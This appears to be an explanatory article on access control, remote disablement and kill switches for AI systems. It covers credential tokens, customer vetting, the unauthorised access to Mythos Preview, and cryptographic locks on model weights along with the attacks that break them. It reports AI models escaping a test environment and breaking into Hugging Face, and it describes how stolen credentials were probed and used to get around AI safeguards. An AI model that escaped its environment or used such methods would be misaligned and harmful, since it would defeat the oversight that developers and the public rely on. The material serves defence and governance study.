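# Access control and remote disablement for AI systems: verifying authorised use, locking models with keys, and restoring them after an intrusion

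## What does it take to lock, disable and reset an AI system?

Access control for an AI system determines who may run it and what they may do with it. Remote disablement means stopping the system, or one person's use of it, from somewhere other than the machine it runs on. Banks have long done both with cards, and telephone companies with handsets. AI adds a difficulty because a trained model is a file containing its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and anyone with a usable copy can run the model.

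Someone who has stolen a model's weights needs little else to run it. The research organisation RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists two other requirements, computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them anyway. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked, and the leak could not be reversed.

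US lawmakers returned to the subject in July 2026, when two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require the largest developers to keep the technical means of shutting their systems down. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The bill was still in committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

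### From verification to reset

Full control of an AI system is a cycle in which someone verifies the user, unlocks the model, lets it run, detects misuse or an intrusion, stops the system, investigates, resets it and unlocks it again. Each step depends on a proof, and who needs that proof varies between steps.

| Step | What has to be proved | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | The request comes from the party it claims to come from, and that party has permission | The service or program that guards the model |
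| Unlock | The machine asking for the key is running approved software | Whoever holds the key |
| Run | The model is the approved version and the permission still stands | The operator, and the developer if someone else owns the machine |
| Detect | The activity falls outside permitted use | The operator's security staff or their monitoring software |
| Stop | The order comes from someone entitled to give it; afterwards, that every copy has stopped | The machine first, then the person who gave the order |
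| Investigate | Nobody has altered the weights or the records since the stop | Investigators, and sometimes a regulator |
| Reset | The replacement is a known good version and the intruder has no way back in | Whoever will approve the restart |
| Unlock again | An entitled person has approved this particular restart | The lock |

Restarting an AI system calls for stronger proof than stopping it, because a mistaken restart can hand the system back to the intruder, while a mistaken stop usually interrupts service for a few hours. This is a reason to let a few people stop a system quickly and to make restarting slower and harder. Stopping should not be too easy, though, since an attacker who only wants to cause disruption will target the stop order.

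The Kill Switch Act mostly concerns the disabling step. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a developer that received an emergency order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, notify affected users where possible, and confirm that the measures were in place. Officials could then check this through audits, operating data or on-site inspections. The developer might also have to move dependent services to a backup or to an earlier version of the model.

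### The tools of proof

Nearly all of these proofs rely on a few ideas from computer security. For example, a hospital might use a model to summarise patients' notes.

Authentication checks that a user is the person the account belongs to, and authorisation determines what that user may do. When a nurse logs in with a password and a code from her phone, the system authenticates her. It may then authorise her to summarise notes from her own ward but not to change the model's settings. Either control can fail while the other works. A thief with her password and phone can get past authentication, even if her permissions are set correctly. Authorisation fails if a careless administrator gives every nurse control of the settings, even if every login is genuine.

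Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret value, can restore it. If a burglar takes a disk of encrypted weights from the hospital's server room and the key is stored elsewhere, the burglar can't read the weights. But a processor ordinarily needs readable weights to compute with them, so a readable copy exists somewhere while the model runs. Much of the engineering in this field is about where to keep that copy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against the most capable states, would allow decryption only inside the accelerator, the specialised chip that does the model's arithmetic.

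A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of a standard hash function that turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters. A small change to the text would produce a very different string. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the text or find another text with the same string. The hospital can record the hash of the approved weights and compute it again each night. A mismatch means that something has changed. Mittelsteadt notes that such techniques deter and detect tampering but do not prevent it. A hash alone also does not identify who made the file, and an intruder who can replace both the weights and the recorded hash will pass the check.

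A developer can digitally sign an update by computing its hash and combining the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Orders to stop or restart a system can also be signed, but an intruder who kept a copy of a restart order signed in March could send it again in June, and it would still pass the check. A safe restart order therefore includes something new each time, such as a one-time number that the locked machine has just issued.

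Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires, as when a hospital cancels a nurse's login because she has resigned. It works only on devices that learn of the cancellation, so a laptop that checks credentials without a network connection will keep accepting her login. Designers get around this with an expiring licence, a signed permission that lapses unless someone renews it. The issuer can then stop the system by not renewing the licence.

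Because the licence must be renewed, the system's designers have to decide what happens when the hospital loses its connection to the licence server. The summarising model can fail closed, meaning it stops working, or fail open, meaning it keeps running. If it fails closed, staff lose it in the middle of a shift. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns of this kind of harm, in which a model suddenly becomes unavailable and disrupts workflows overnight. If the model fails open, anyone can avoid the check by unplugging the network cable. Failing open may be tolerable if the check is only meant to guard against accidents, but it gives almost no protection against the machine's owner.

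### Where the check can sit

Developers usually control access through an online service. Users send text to the developer's computers and get text back, without access to the weights (black-box access). The developer can check credentials, watch for misuse and close accounts. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated this kind of controlled access as technically ready, with no hurdles to putting it in place. If someone steals the weights, however, the developer can control only the accounts on its own service. Sella Nevo of RAND explains in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that monitoring at the service doesn't affect someone who runs the model independently.

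A check can also be attached to the weights themselves. The simple version is encryption, which protects the weights if a thief has only the encrypted file, but not if the thief took a decrypted copy from a running machine. A model lock alters the model itself so that it produces useless output, or refuses, unless it receives the right key or credential. The lock stays in place when someone copies the file, but a thief with the file has white-box access, meaning access to the weights themselves, and can study and retrain them. Nevo notes that further training can remove guardrails that developers train into a model. If removing a lock costs a small fraction of what it costs to train a comparable model, the lock does little more than delay the thief.

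The third place for these controls is the hardware. A chip could run only while it holds a current licence, or a key holder could release the key only after remote attestation, in which the device provides signed evidence of what it is running. After a theft, hardware controls still work on every chip that has the mechanism, but a thief can avoid them by using ordinary chips unless the weights can run only on particular hardware. As of mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues rated both tying weights to particular hardware and building usage controls into chips as "low" in readiness, meaning that the techniques had no working prototypes. They rated data-centre controls, including switches that cut off the chips, as "high", so the mechanisms that would matter most after a theft were the least developed.

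A vendor can lose control of a copy of its model even if nobody steals it. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told a US appeals court that it had no visibility into its models, and no kill switch for them, once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). According to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, the filing answered the government's attempt to brand the company a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had a reason to make this claim. The claim is still technically plausible, because a developer that cannot reach a classified network cannot send a stop order to a model running on it. The developer would need a lock in the weights or the hardware that works without contact.

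### Who the lock has to withstand

An outsider with a stolen credential looks like a customer. RAND lists common ways to gain such access, including tricking staff, guessing passwords, finding exposed credentials, and widening one's access once inside. In the Hugging Face breach the intruders were AI models, and by OpenAI's account they used stolen credentials together with a previously unknown software flaw. Verification has already failed against such an intruder, so the defence depends on noticing odd behaviour and revoking the credential fast. If the credential gives only black-box access, revoking it ends the intrusion, but the intruder keeps whatever has already been collected. That loss may be substantial, because RAND also counts training an imitation on a model's outputs as a way of stealing the model.

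Insiders can misuse their own credentials without having to steal any. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The usual safeguard is to require two people for any critical operation, and Thiergart and colleagues require this for operations on protected models. They also treat a misaligned or compromised AI model as an insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems, although their draft contains no measures specific to this threat. Requiring two people also matters during a reset, because a single dishonest administrator could otherwise declare a tampered version clean.

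RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups that range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. For the most capable attackers, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. One of their defences is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights. At an illustrative cap of one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to get out, which gives the defenders time to notice. Once the file is out, only a lock in the weights or in the hardware can still protect the model.

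The owner of the hardware may be a paying customer who wants to keep running a model after the licence lapses, or to use chips in ways their maker forbids. Such an owner has plenty of time to disconnect the machine, set its clock back so that an old licence looks current, or open the case and probe the circuits. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. A protection that keeps a cloud company's staff away from a customer's data can therefore be far too weak to stop a determined owner with a laboratory.

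Cryptography helps least against a vendor or government that misuses the switch, because an abusive shutdown order can carry the same valid signature as a justified one. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic, a supplier, was meddling in how the military used the company's technology. Critics of the Kill Switch Act worry instead about government interference. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the measure "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to create unforeseen problems. That is a prediction about a power nobody has yet held, but the bill would keep restrictions in force while officials reconsidered an order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court. One safeguard is that the company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the government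 no direct access to developers' servers.

### Four meanings of "kill switch"

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, say it is still unclear who would shut an AI system down, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Part of the confusion arises because people use "kill" for at least four different acts.

The mildest measure is ending one user's access. The Kill Switch Act lists suspending an account, a user or a pattern of use as one power, and ending user access in general as another. Governments can also cut off users by other means. The bill's sponsors say the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. After a cutoff, the model keeps running for any remaining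 users, or for the developer alone if all users lose access.

A developer might also disable only one capability, such as a model's ability to execute code, and leave it able to answer questions. Anadolu Agency lists this among the bill's graduated measures, along with cutting the system's computing power. Disabling one capability suits cases where the danger lies in a single function, provided that the developer can separate that function from the rest.

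Most people picture disabling an AI system as stopping a running model. The bill's phrase for this is to "stop inference", inference being the work a model does to produce its outputs. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* describes how he returned to the idea in 2026. His expert panel has since recommended that developers demonstrate the ability, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A demonstration is stronger evidence than a written assurance, but it can cover only the copies a developer knows about and can reach. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and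 that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. A stopped model also remains on disk, so whoever controls the machine can restart it.

Making stored weights unusable is the only one of the four that acts on the file itself. The operator can erase the weights or, if every copy is encrypted, destroy the key. Neither affects a readable copy that someone else holds. Destruction also hinders investigation and reset, because investigators need the weights as evidence and operators need a good version to restore. The Kill Switch Act would therefore require developers to preserve the weights after an emergency order. If the operator plans to restart the system, it is better to withdraw the key from every machine and store it where the intruder cannot reach it.

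## How does an online AI service check who is using it?

An online service can check every request before running the model. Suppose the hospital's summarising program sends a nurse's request to a developer's service. The program attaches a credential, which the service uses to identify the account. The service then looks up the account's limits, such as which models it can use and how much it can spend. If the request is within those limits, the model runs. Otherwise the service returns an error, usually with code 401 if authentication failed and 403 if the account lacks permission. The service should log the time, account, model and outcome of every request.

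Anthropic's *Authentication* lists three kinds of credential for the Claude models. The simplest is an API key, a fixed secret that a customer's program sends with each request to the application programming interface (API), the channel through which programs call a service. A customer can instead use a short-lived token obtained through its own login system. Anthropic also issues short-lived tokens to genuine copies of a customer's registered iPhone or Mac app, which helps keep out imitation apps.

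An API key works for anyone who has it, and it identifies only an account. If the hospital uses one key for its whole program, the developer can't tell one nurse from another, and only the hospital's own records show who made each request.

### What a thief gains from a key or a token

A signed token carries its own limits. The usual format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a short text made up of named fields and a digital signature. When a nurse logs in at 09:00, the hospital's login server might give her program this one:

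| Field | Example | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The hospital's login server | It trusts this issuer, and the signature matches the issuer's public key |
| User | Nurse 417 | The account is one it recognises |
| Audience | The summarising service | The token is meant for this service and no other |
| Scope | Summarise notes, ward 6 | The request asks for nothing more |
| Expiry | 09:15 | The time has not passed |

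A thief who copies the token at 09:05 can summarise ward 6's notes for ten minutes. The thief can't gain more access by editing the ward or expiry time in the token, because the signature would no longer match. If the thief instead copies an API key on 1 March and nobody notices until 1 June, the thief has 92 days to do anything the key allows.

Short token lifetimes also reduce the need for revocation. A service could check every request against a list of cancelled tokens, but this adds delay and another component that can fail, so many designers let tokens expire within minutes instead.

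Anthropic made this kind of login generally available for Claude in June 2026, according to its announcement, *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A workload is a running program, and federation means that one organisation accepts another's logins. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains that the customer's program presents a signed JWT from a login system the customer already runs. Anthropic checks it against rules the customer has set and returns a short-lived access token tied to a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. The customer can then turn off API keys in that workspace, according to the developer's guide *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need an API Key*. The customer needs to write the rules carefully, because a rule that accepts every program in the company gives all of them the same access.

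Another developer's post, *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key*, sums up the result as "Zero static secrets". This is true only if the program can prove its identity to the login system without a stored secret, as programs on the large cloud platforms often can. In *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a tutorial from the login software maker WSO2, the program first sends an ID and a secret to the login server. Someone who steals that secret can keep obtaining new tokens, as can an intruder who controls the hospital's server. The hospital would therefore have to revoke the server's right to request tokens and wait for the old ones to expire.

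### The trade in stolen credentials

Thieves steal these credentials and sell the access. In one operation, which the cloud-security company Sysdig described in *LLMjacking* (2024), attackers took cloud credentials from a server running outdated software and tested them against ten AI services. In some tests they asked for an answer of an impossible length. An error about the length meant that the credential had permission to use the model, while an "access denied" error meant that it didn't, and neither request ran up a bill that the victim might notice. Sysdig also found signs that the attackers were using a relay program, which would let them sell access to a model without showing buyers the stolen credentials.

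Sysdig calculated that an attack like this could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. That is a worst case based on the service's usage limits, and Sysdig sells products to detect such attacks. People buy stolen access because the victim pays these computing costs and the provider sees the victim's account instead of the buyer's.

Microsoft made similar allegations in a lawsuit filed in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It accused ten unnamed people of systematically stealing API keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They allegedly used the keys with a custom program to get around the service's safeguards and generate harmful images. Microsoft said it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the network had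 resold access to others. These are one party's claims, and neither Microsoft nor Sysdig measured the size of the trade. Both cases involve the long-lived credentials that short-lived tokens are meant to replace.

### Lending authority to an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions, such as searching records or sending messages, on someone's behalf. The easiest way to give it access is to let it log in as the user. The agent then has all of the user's permissions, and the log doesn't show whether the user or the agent took a given action.

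Giving the agent only an account of its own creates a different problem. Suppose one agent serves every nurse and can read the notes of every ward. A nurse who is allowed to read only ward 6's notes asks it about a patient on ward 9. The records system releases the notes because the agent has permission to read them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its wide powers for someone who lacks them. *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key* warns that Anthropic's federation could lead to such errors, because it identifies the calling program but not the person that program is acting for.

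A better token identifies both the user and the agent. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, recommended that an agent act on a user's behalf under its own identity instead of impersonating the user. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to use your account" screens, already had an extension for this, called token exchange. In the resulting token, one field identifies the nurse and another identifies the agent acting for her.

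When an AI agent acts for a nurse, it should ideally be able to take only actions that meet three conditions: the nurse is allowed to take them, the agent is allowed to take them, and the nurse has approved them for this task. Suppose the nurse may read and edit notes on wards 6 and 7, the agent may read notes on every ward, and the nurse has approved a task on ward 6. The agent can then only read ward 6's notes. If it passes part of the job to another agent, the second agent should get a new token with the same permissions or fewer.

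The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, applies part of this idea. Its 2025 authorisation rules, which build on OAuth, require the agent's software to name the tool server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. A server that needs to call another service must get a separate token instead of passing on the one it received. Without these rules, a malicious or hacked calendar tool could reuse a nurse's token on the records system. However, MCP makes authorisation optional, so a tool can follow the protocol without requiring a login.

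If the nurse withdraws her approval for an agent's task, the login server stops issuing tokens for that task, and the agent's access ends when its current token expires. If the agent is faulty, an administrator can disable its account, which stops its work for every nurse. Agents that have handed work to other agents are harder to stop, because each helper may hold its own token. Those tokens will keep working after the nurse withdraws her approval unless the login system can trace them back to it. The OpenID Foundation considered existing standards adequate for agents inside a single organisation, but not for agents that work across several organisations or for long periods without supervision.

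The standards are still at an early stage. Engineers from Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity and Defakto Security have written a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST proposed a demonstration project in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked for comments on how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and log their actions. It also asked about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page redirect an agent. No token can prevent this by itself, because the hijacked agent is using permissions that its user gave it, but narrow permissions limit the damage.

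### Vetting the people behind the account

Most online services let anyone with a payment card open an account. That is a weak check for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because a request to test a flaw can look the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough for releasing such capabilities to everyone. Some developers therefore vet customers before giving them the most capable models or looser restrictions.

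Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders early access to the model Claude Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. It chose organisations mainly by how much harm an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access, but Anthropic did not list them in the announcement.

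Anthropic has published much more about a second route, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Approved users get fewer refusals when they do security work. In October 2026 the company divided the programme into three tiers and included its Mythos models:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
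| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; reviewed with the US government |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A driving licence doesn't establish nationality, which can matter when a government puts export controls on a model, as the US did with Anthropic's Fable 5. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Testing firms applying for Red Team Access need independent evidence of their work, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms can instead show a year-old business registration, two certified testers, a recent client reference or report, and public information about their services.

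The programme also limits what a thief could do with an approved customer's credentials. Defense Access customers must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys and requires a second factor that a fake login page can't capture. On Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys. These tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

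After most business customers are approved, an administrator still has to assign the access to a particular workspace or group of staff. On the console, this can't be the default workspace. The limit on users there fails closed, meaning that if a customer on either of the higher tiers exceeds it, every workspace loses the special access until the number comes back down. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also normally requires customers to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, which reduces their privacy.

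Vetting may be weakest on the customer's internal security controls, because the applicant itself attests to many of them. A firm that says it runs background checks might run poor ones. Vetting also can't show what an honest applicant's employees will do later, although the named accounts make them easier to trace.

OpenAI introduced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need more permissive models can apply for an invitation. In May, OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing. In ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, OpenAI says Daybreak combines greater defensive capability with "trust, verification, proportional safeguards, and accountability". This describes an aim more than a procedure, and Anthropic's published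 rules are far more specific.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview despite Glasswing's restrictions on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report, describes the forum as a Discord chat channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. They use bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that companies have left exposed. One person involved worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had permission to use its models and software for evaluation work. The group relied partly on that permission, and found Mythos by guessing its online location from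 the format Anthropic had used for other models.

The people who misused one supplier's access knew the format from a breach at another, Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models and works with several large developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool for calling AI models. A group called TeamPCP had compromised the tool, and another called Lapsus$ used the compromise to get into Mercor, where it allegedly took about four terabytes of data.

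Reports describe the guess differently. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the users guessed a web address. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, said they had reportedly just changed a model name. These may be the same thing, since a model's name is often part of the address or the request.

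Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models and had not given Mythos any cybersecurity tasks. They built simple websites instead, partly to avoid detection. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly still had access when the story came out, two weeks after the launch (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

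Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of access beyond that vendor's environment. It did not confirm the guessed location or the link to Mercor. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access was probably real. How they got in and what they did with the model are much less certain, because that account comes from one anonymous person who, from Bloomberg's wording, seems to have been the contractor's worker.

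If that account is right, the main failure was in authorisation. The worker's login was genuine, but it should not have given access to Mythos. Even a hard-to-guess address does not check whether a user has permission, and this one was not hard to guess. The service should have refused any account not on a list of approved Mythos users, even if it had permission to use other Anthropic models.

It is less clear whose check should have caught this. The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of a vendor that held credentials for its systems. If the vendor had no right to use Mythos, Anthropic's own service could have refused the request. If it did, requests from its systems would have looked legitimate to Anthropic, and the vendor needed to separate the staff who could use Mythos from those who couldn't. Either way, *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's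 Mythos* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reasonably calls for closer scrutiny of AI vendors.

Short-lived tokens alone would probably not have prevented the misuse, because a worker with a valid login could have kept getting new ones. They would have helped if the worker had passed a copied credential to the others, but the reports don't establish how the rest of the group connected. Requiring a company-controlled device would have made sharing harder. A log of which account used which model might have exposed the group even though its prompts were harmless, since an evaluator's account had no reason to call Mythos on launch day.

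David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said, without giving evidence, that China must already have got in. His first point is a good argument for approving individual people instead of whole companies. Anthropic's October rules for Red Team and Specialized Access do this by letting customers add only people from the team named in the application. But those rules cover customers, and the worker in the Mythos case came from a contractor, so Anthropic would need equally strict checks on its own suppliers.

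## Can a model's weights be made useless without a secret key?

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but a running model needs a readable copy, which an intruder can steal. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but according to *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), they need so much computing power that they are barely practical. A developer can release the key only to verified machines, but those machines also need a readable copy.

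If a program checks a product key once and then runs normally, an attacker can also alter it to skip the check. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) makes the key part of the model's arithmetic, so there is no yes-or-no check to skip. With a wrong key, the model still runs, but its answers are no better than guesses.

Designers of such locks have to balance protection against computation. If a lock changes every weight, a thief gets no usable weights, but the machine has to undo every change to run the model. Changing only a few weights or signals takes less computation but leaves a thief with the rest of the trained model intact.

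### Flipping the signs of neurons

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

In 2020 Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed the hardware-protected neural network (HPNN), which gives each of a chosen set of neurons one bit of a secret key. As Li and colleagues describe it, the bit decides whether to flip the sign of the neuron's sum:

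output = f((−1)^k × z)

Here z is the sum, f is the function and k is the key bit, either 0 or 1. The developer trains the network with the key in place, so the weights suit only that key. The key stays inside the chip.

Suppose a tiny network for reading chest X-rays has two locked neurons, A and B, and the right key is 0 for A and 1 for B. For one X-ray, A's sum is 3 and B's is −2. The next layer adds the two outputs and subtracts 4, and a result above zero means pneumonia.

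| Key (A, B) | Output of A | Output of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (right) | 3 | 2 | 1: pneumonia |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | −4: healthy |
| 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | −1: healthy |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | −2: healthy |

The model detects the pneumonia only with the right key. A thief could try all four keys in this example, but a 100-bit key has more than 10^30 possible values.

A thief who can also query a working copy, such as one on a licensed chip, can search for the key without guessing blindly. The thief replaces each key bit with an adjustable number between −1 and 1, nudges the numbers to bring the stolen model's outputs closer to the working copy's, and finally rounds each one to a key bit. Li and colleagues tried this on a sign-flipping lock in a language model with about four billion weights. In several settings they recovered every bit of the key, with a limit of two hours per attempt. A thief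 who knows the key can also remove the lock permanently. Reversing the sign of all B's weights has the same effect as flipping its sum, so the thief can save an ordinary copy that runs on any chip.

The thief can also ignore the key and retrain the model. Alam and Mukhopadhyay cite an experiment in which attackers with 10% of the training data retrained HPNN-locked models. The models reached 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and 78.53% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Both sets have ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. Alam and Mukhopadhyay do not say how well a new network would have done with the same data, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy came from the stolen weights.

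### Scrambling every weight

Deep-Lock, Alam and Mukhopadhyay's own method, leaves no weight in its original form. It treats each weight as a string of bits, w, and gives it its own key, k:

locked weight = S(w ⊕ k)

The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of w where k has a 1. S is a fixed substitution table from AES, a widely used encryption standard. For instance, if eight bits of a weight are 10110010 and the key is 01100001, flipping gives 11010011, which the table replaces with 01100110. To unlock the weight, the machine applies the table in reverse and flips the same bits back. A standard procedure generates the separate keys from one master key, so the owner has to store only the master key.

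Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested the lock on three image classifiers, the largest of which had about 1.25 million weights. The models were as accurate as before with the right key, but did no better on average than guessing when given 100 randomly chosen wrong keys. Unlocking caused an insignificant delay for the two smaller models but a more noticeable one for the largest, because the machine has to unlock every weight for each query. Dedicated chips could do much of this work in parallel, but Alam and Mukhopadhyay did not test one.

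The Deep-Lock paper also says that the method never leaves the unlocked model in memory, because it unlocks the weights again for each query. The processor still needs the true weights while it answers a query, so an intruder would have less time to copy them but could still do so.

Retraining Deep-Lock's scrambled weights on 10% of the training data left accuracy at the level of guessing on all three models. This is good evidence that the weights are worthless as a starting point, but a thief with that much data may not need them. One of the three models read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where 10% of the training data is 6,000 pictures. In a later paper, *SpanKey*, Yan (2026) trained a small network from scratch on 5,000 MNIST pictures and reached 96.9% accuracy, so the thief would do far better to train a new model than to retrain the stolen one.

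No lock can stop someone from training a different model for the same task. A useful test of a lock therefore compares a thief who has the locked weights with one who has the same data and computing power but no weights. If they do equally well, the lock has made the stolen weights useless.

### Why a long key does not stop retraining

A long key is hard to guess, but this protects the model only if the thief needs that exact key. A thief who retrains the model can use any set of numbers that makes it work, and there may be a great many. Attacks on passport layers, another kind of lock, demonstrate this.

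Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Each channel of the signal has a scale factor γ, which multiplies it, and a shift β, which is added. An ordinary network stores both numbers. In a passport layer, a method that Fan, Ng and Chan introduced in 2019, the network calculates them from secret patterns called a passport:

γ = Avg(W * s₁) and β = Avg(W * s₂)

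W is the weights of the preceding layer, s₁ and s₂ are the two parts of the passport, * is convolution (sliding one pattern over another and summing the products) and Avg takes the average. The owner trains the network to work with this passport and makes the signs of the scale factors encode a signature, which can later serve as proof of ownership.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, realised that a thief needs only workable values of γ and β, not the passport itself. In one network, the locked layer had 64 scale factors, whose signs could form 2^64 patterns. The researchers retrained the network on the full training data, starting from different patterns. Its accuracy stayed close to the original 94.70% each time, although only about 60% of the final signs matched the owner's, so many different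 sets of factors could unlock the same network.

Scale factors rarely change sign during training, which is an obstacle for a thief with little data. Chen and colleagues got around this by adding a small network that takes all of a layer's scale factors and outputs adjusted ones, which makes it easier for signs to change. They then trained only the scale factors and the added network.

The paper's summary says that the attack uses less than 10% of the training data and costs less than 2% in performance. Its detailed results are more mixed:

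| Network and pictures | With the real passport | Forged, using 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 5 locked layers, CIFAR-10 | 88.88% | 88.20% |
| ResNet18, 18 locked layers, CIFAR-10 | 94.81% | 92.11% |
| ResNet18, 10 locked layers, Caltech-256 | 55.43% | 47.85% |

The attacker recovered most of the model's ability even on Caltech-256, which is harder because it has 256 kinds of object and so offers fewer examples of each. With 10,000 pictures the owner had never used, the attacker forged a passport that let a model score 92.17%, compared with 93.12% with the real one. The forged signature can differ greatly from the real one, so the attacker could also claim to own the model.

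Locking more layers made the forgery less accurate but didn't prevent it. Chen and colleagues suggest hiding the positions of the passport layers, which are easy to spot because their scale factors are missing. That would slow the search, but the unlocked layers would still hold everything the network had learned.

### Withholding the most important weights

A lock can also fail when the owner retrains the model for a legitimate reason. If the hospital adapts a locked model to a new department's notes, for example, training changes the weights, and the model may learn to work without the key.

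In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether three earlier locks still worked after a model was retrained. They locked an image network called ResNet-152, trained it on new sets of pictures and ran it without the key. It scored between 76% and 93%, in most cases almost as well as authorised copies. The test was demanding because the network moved from handwritten digits to clothing or photographs and had to relearn much of its task.

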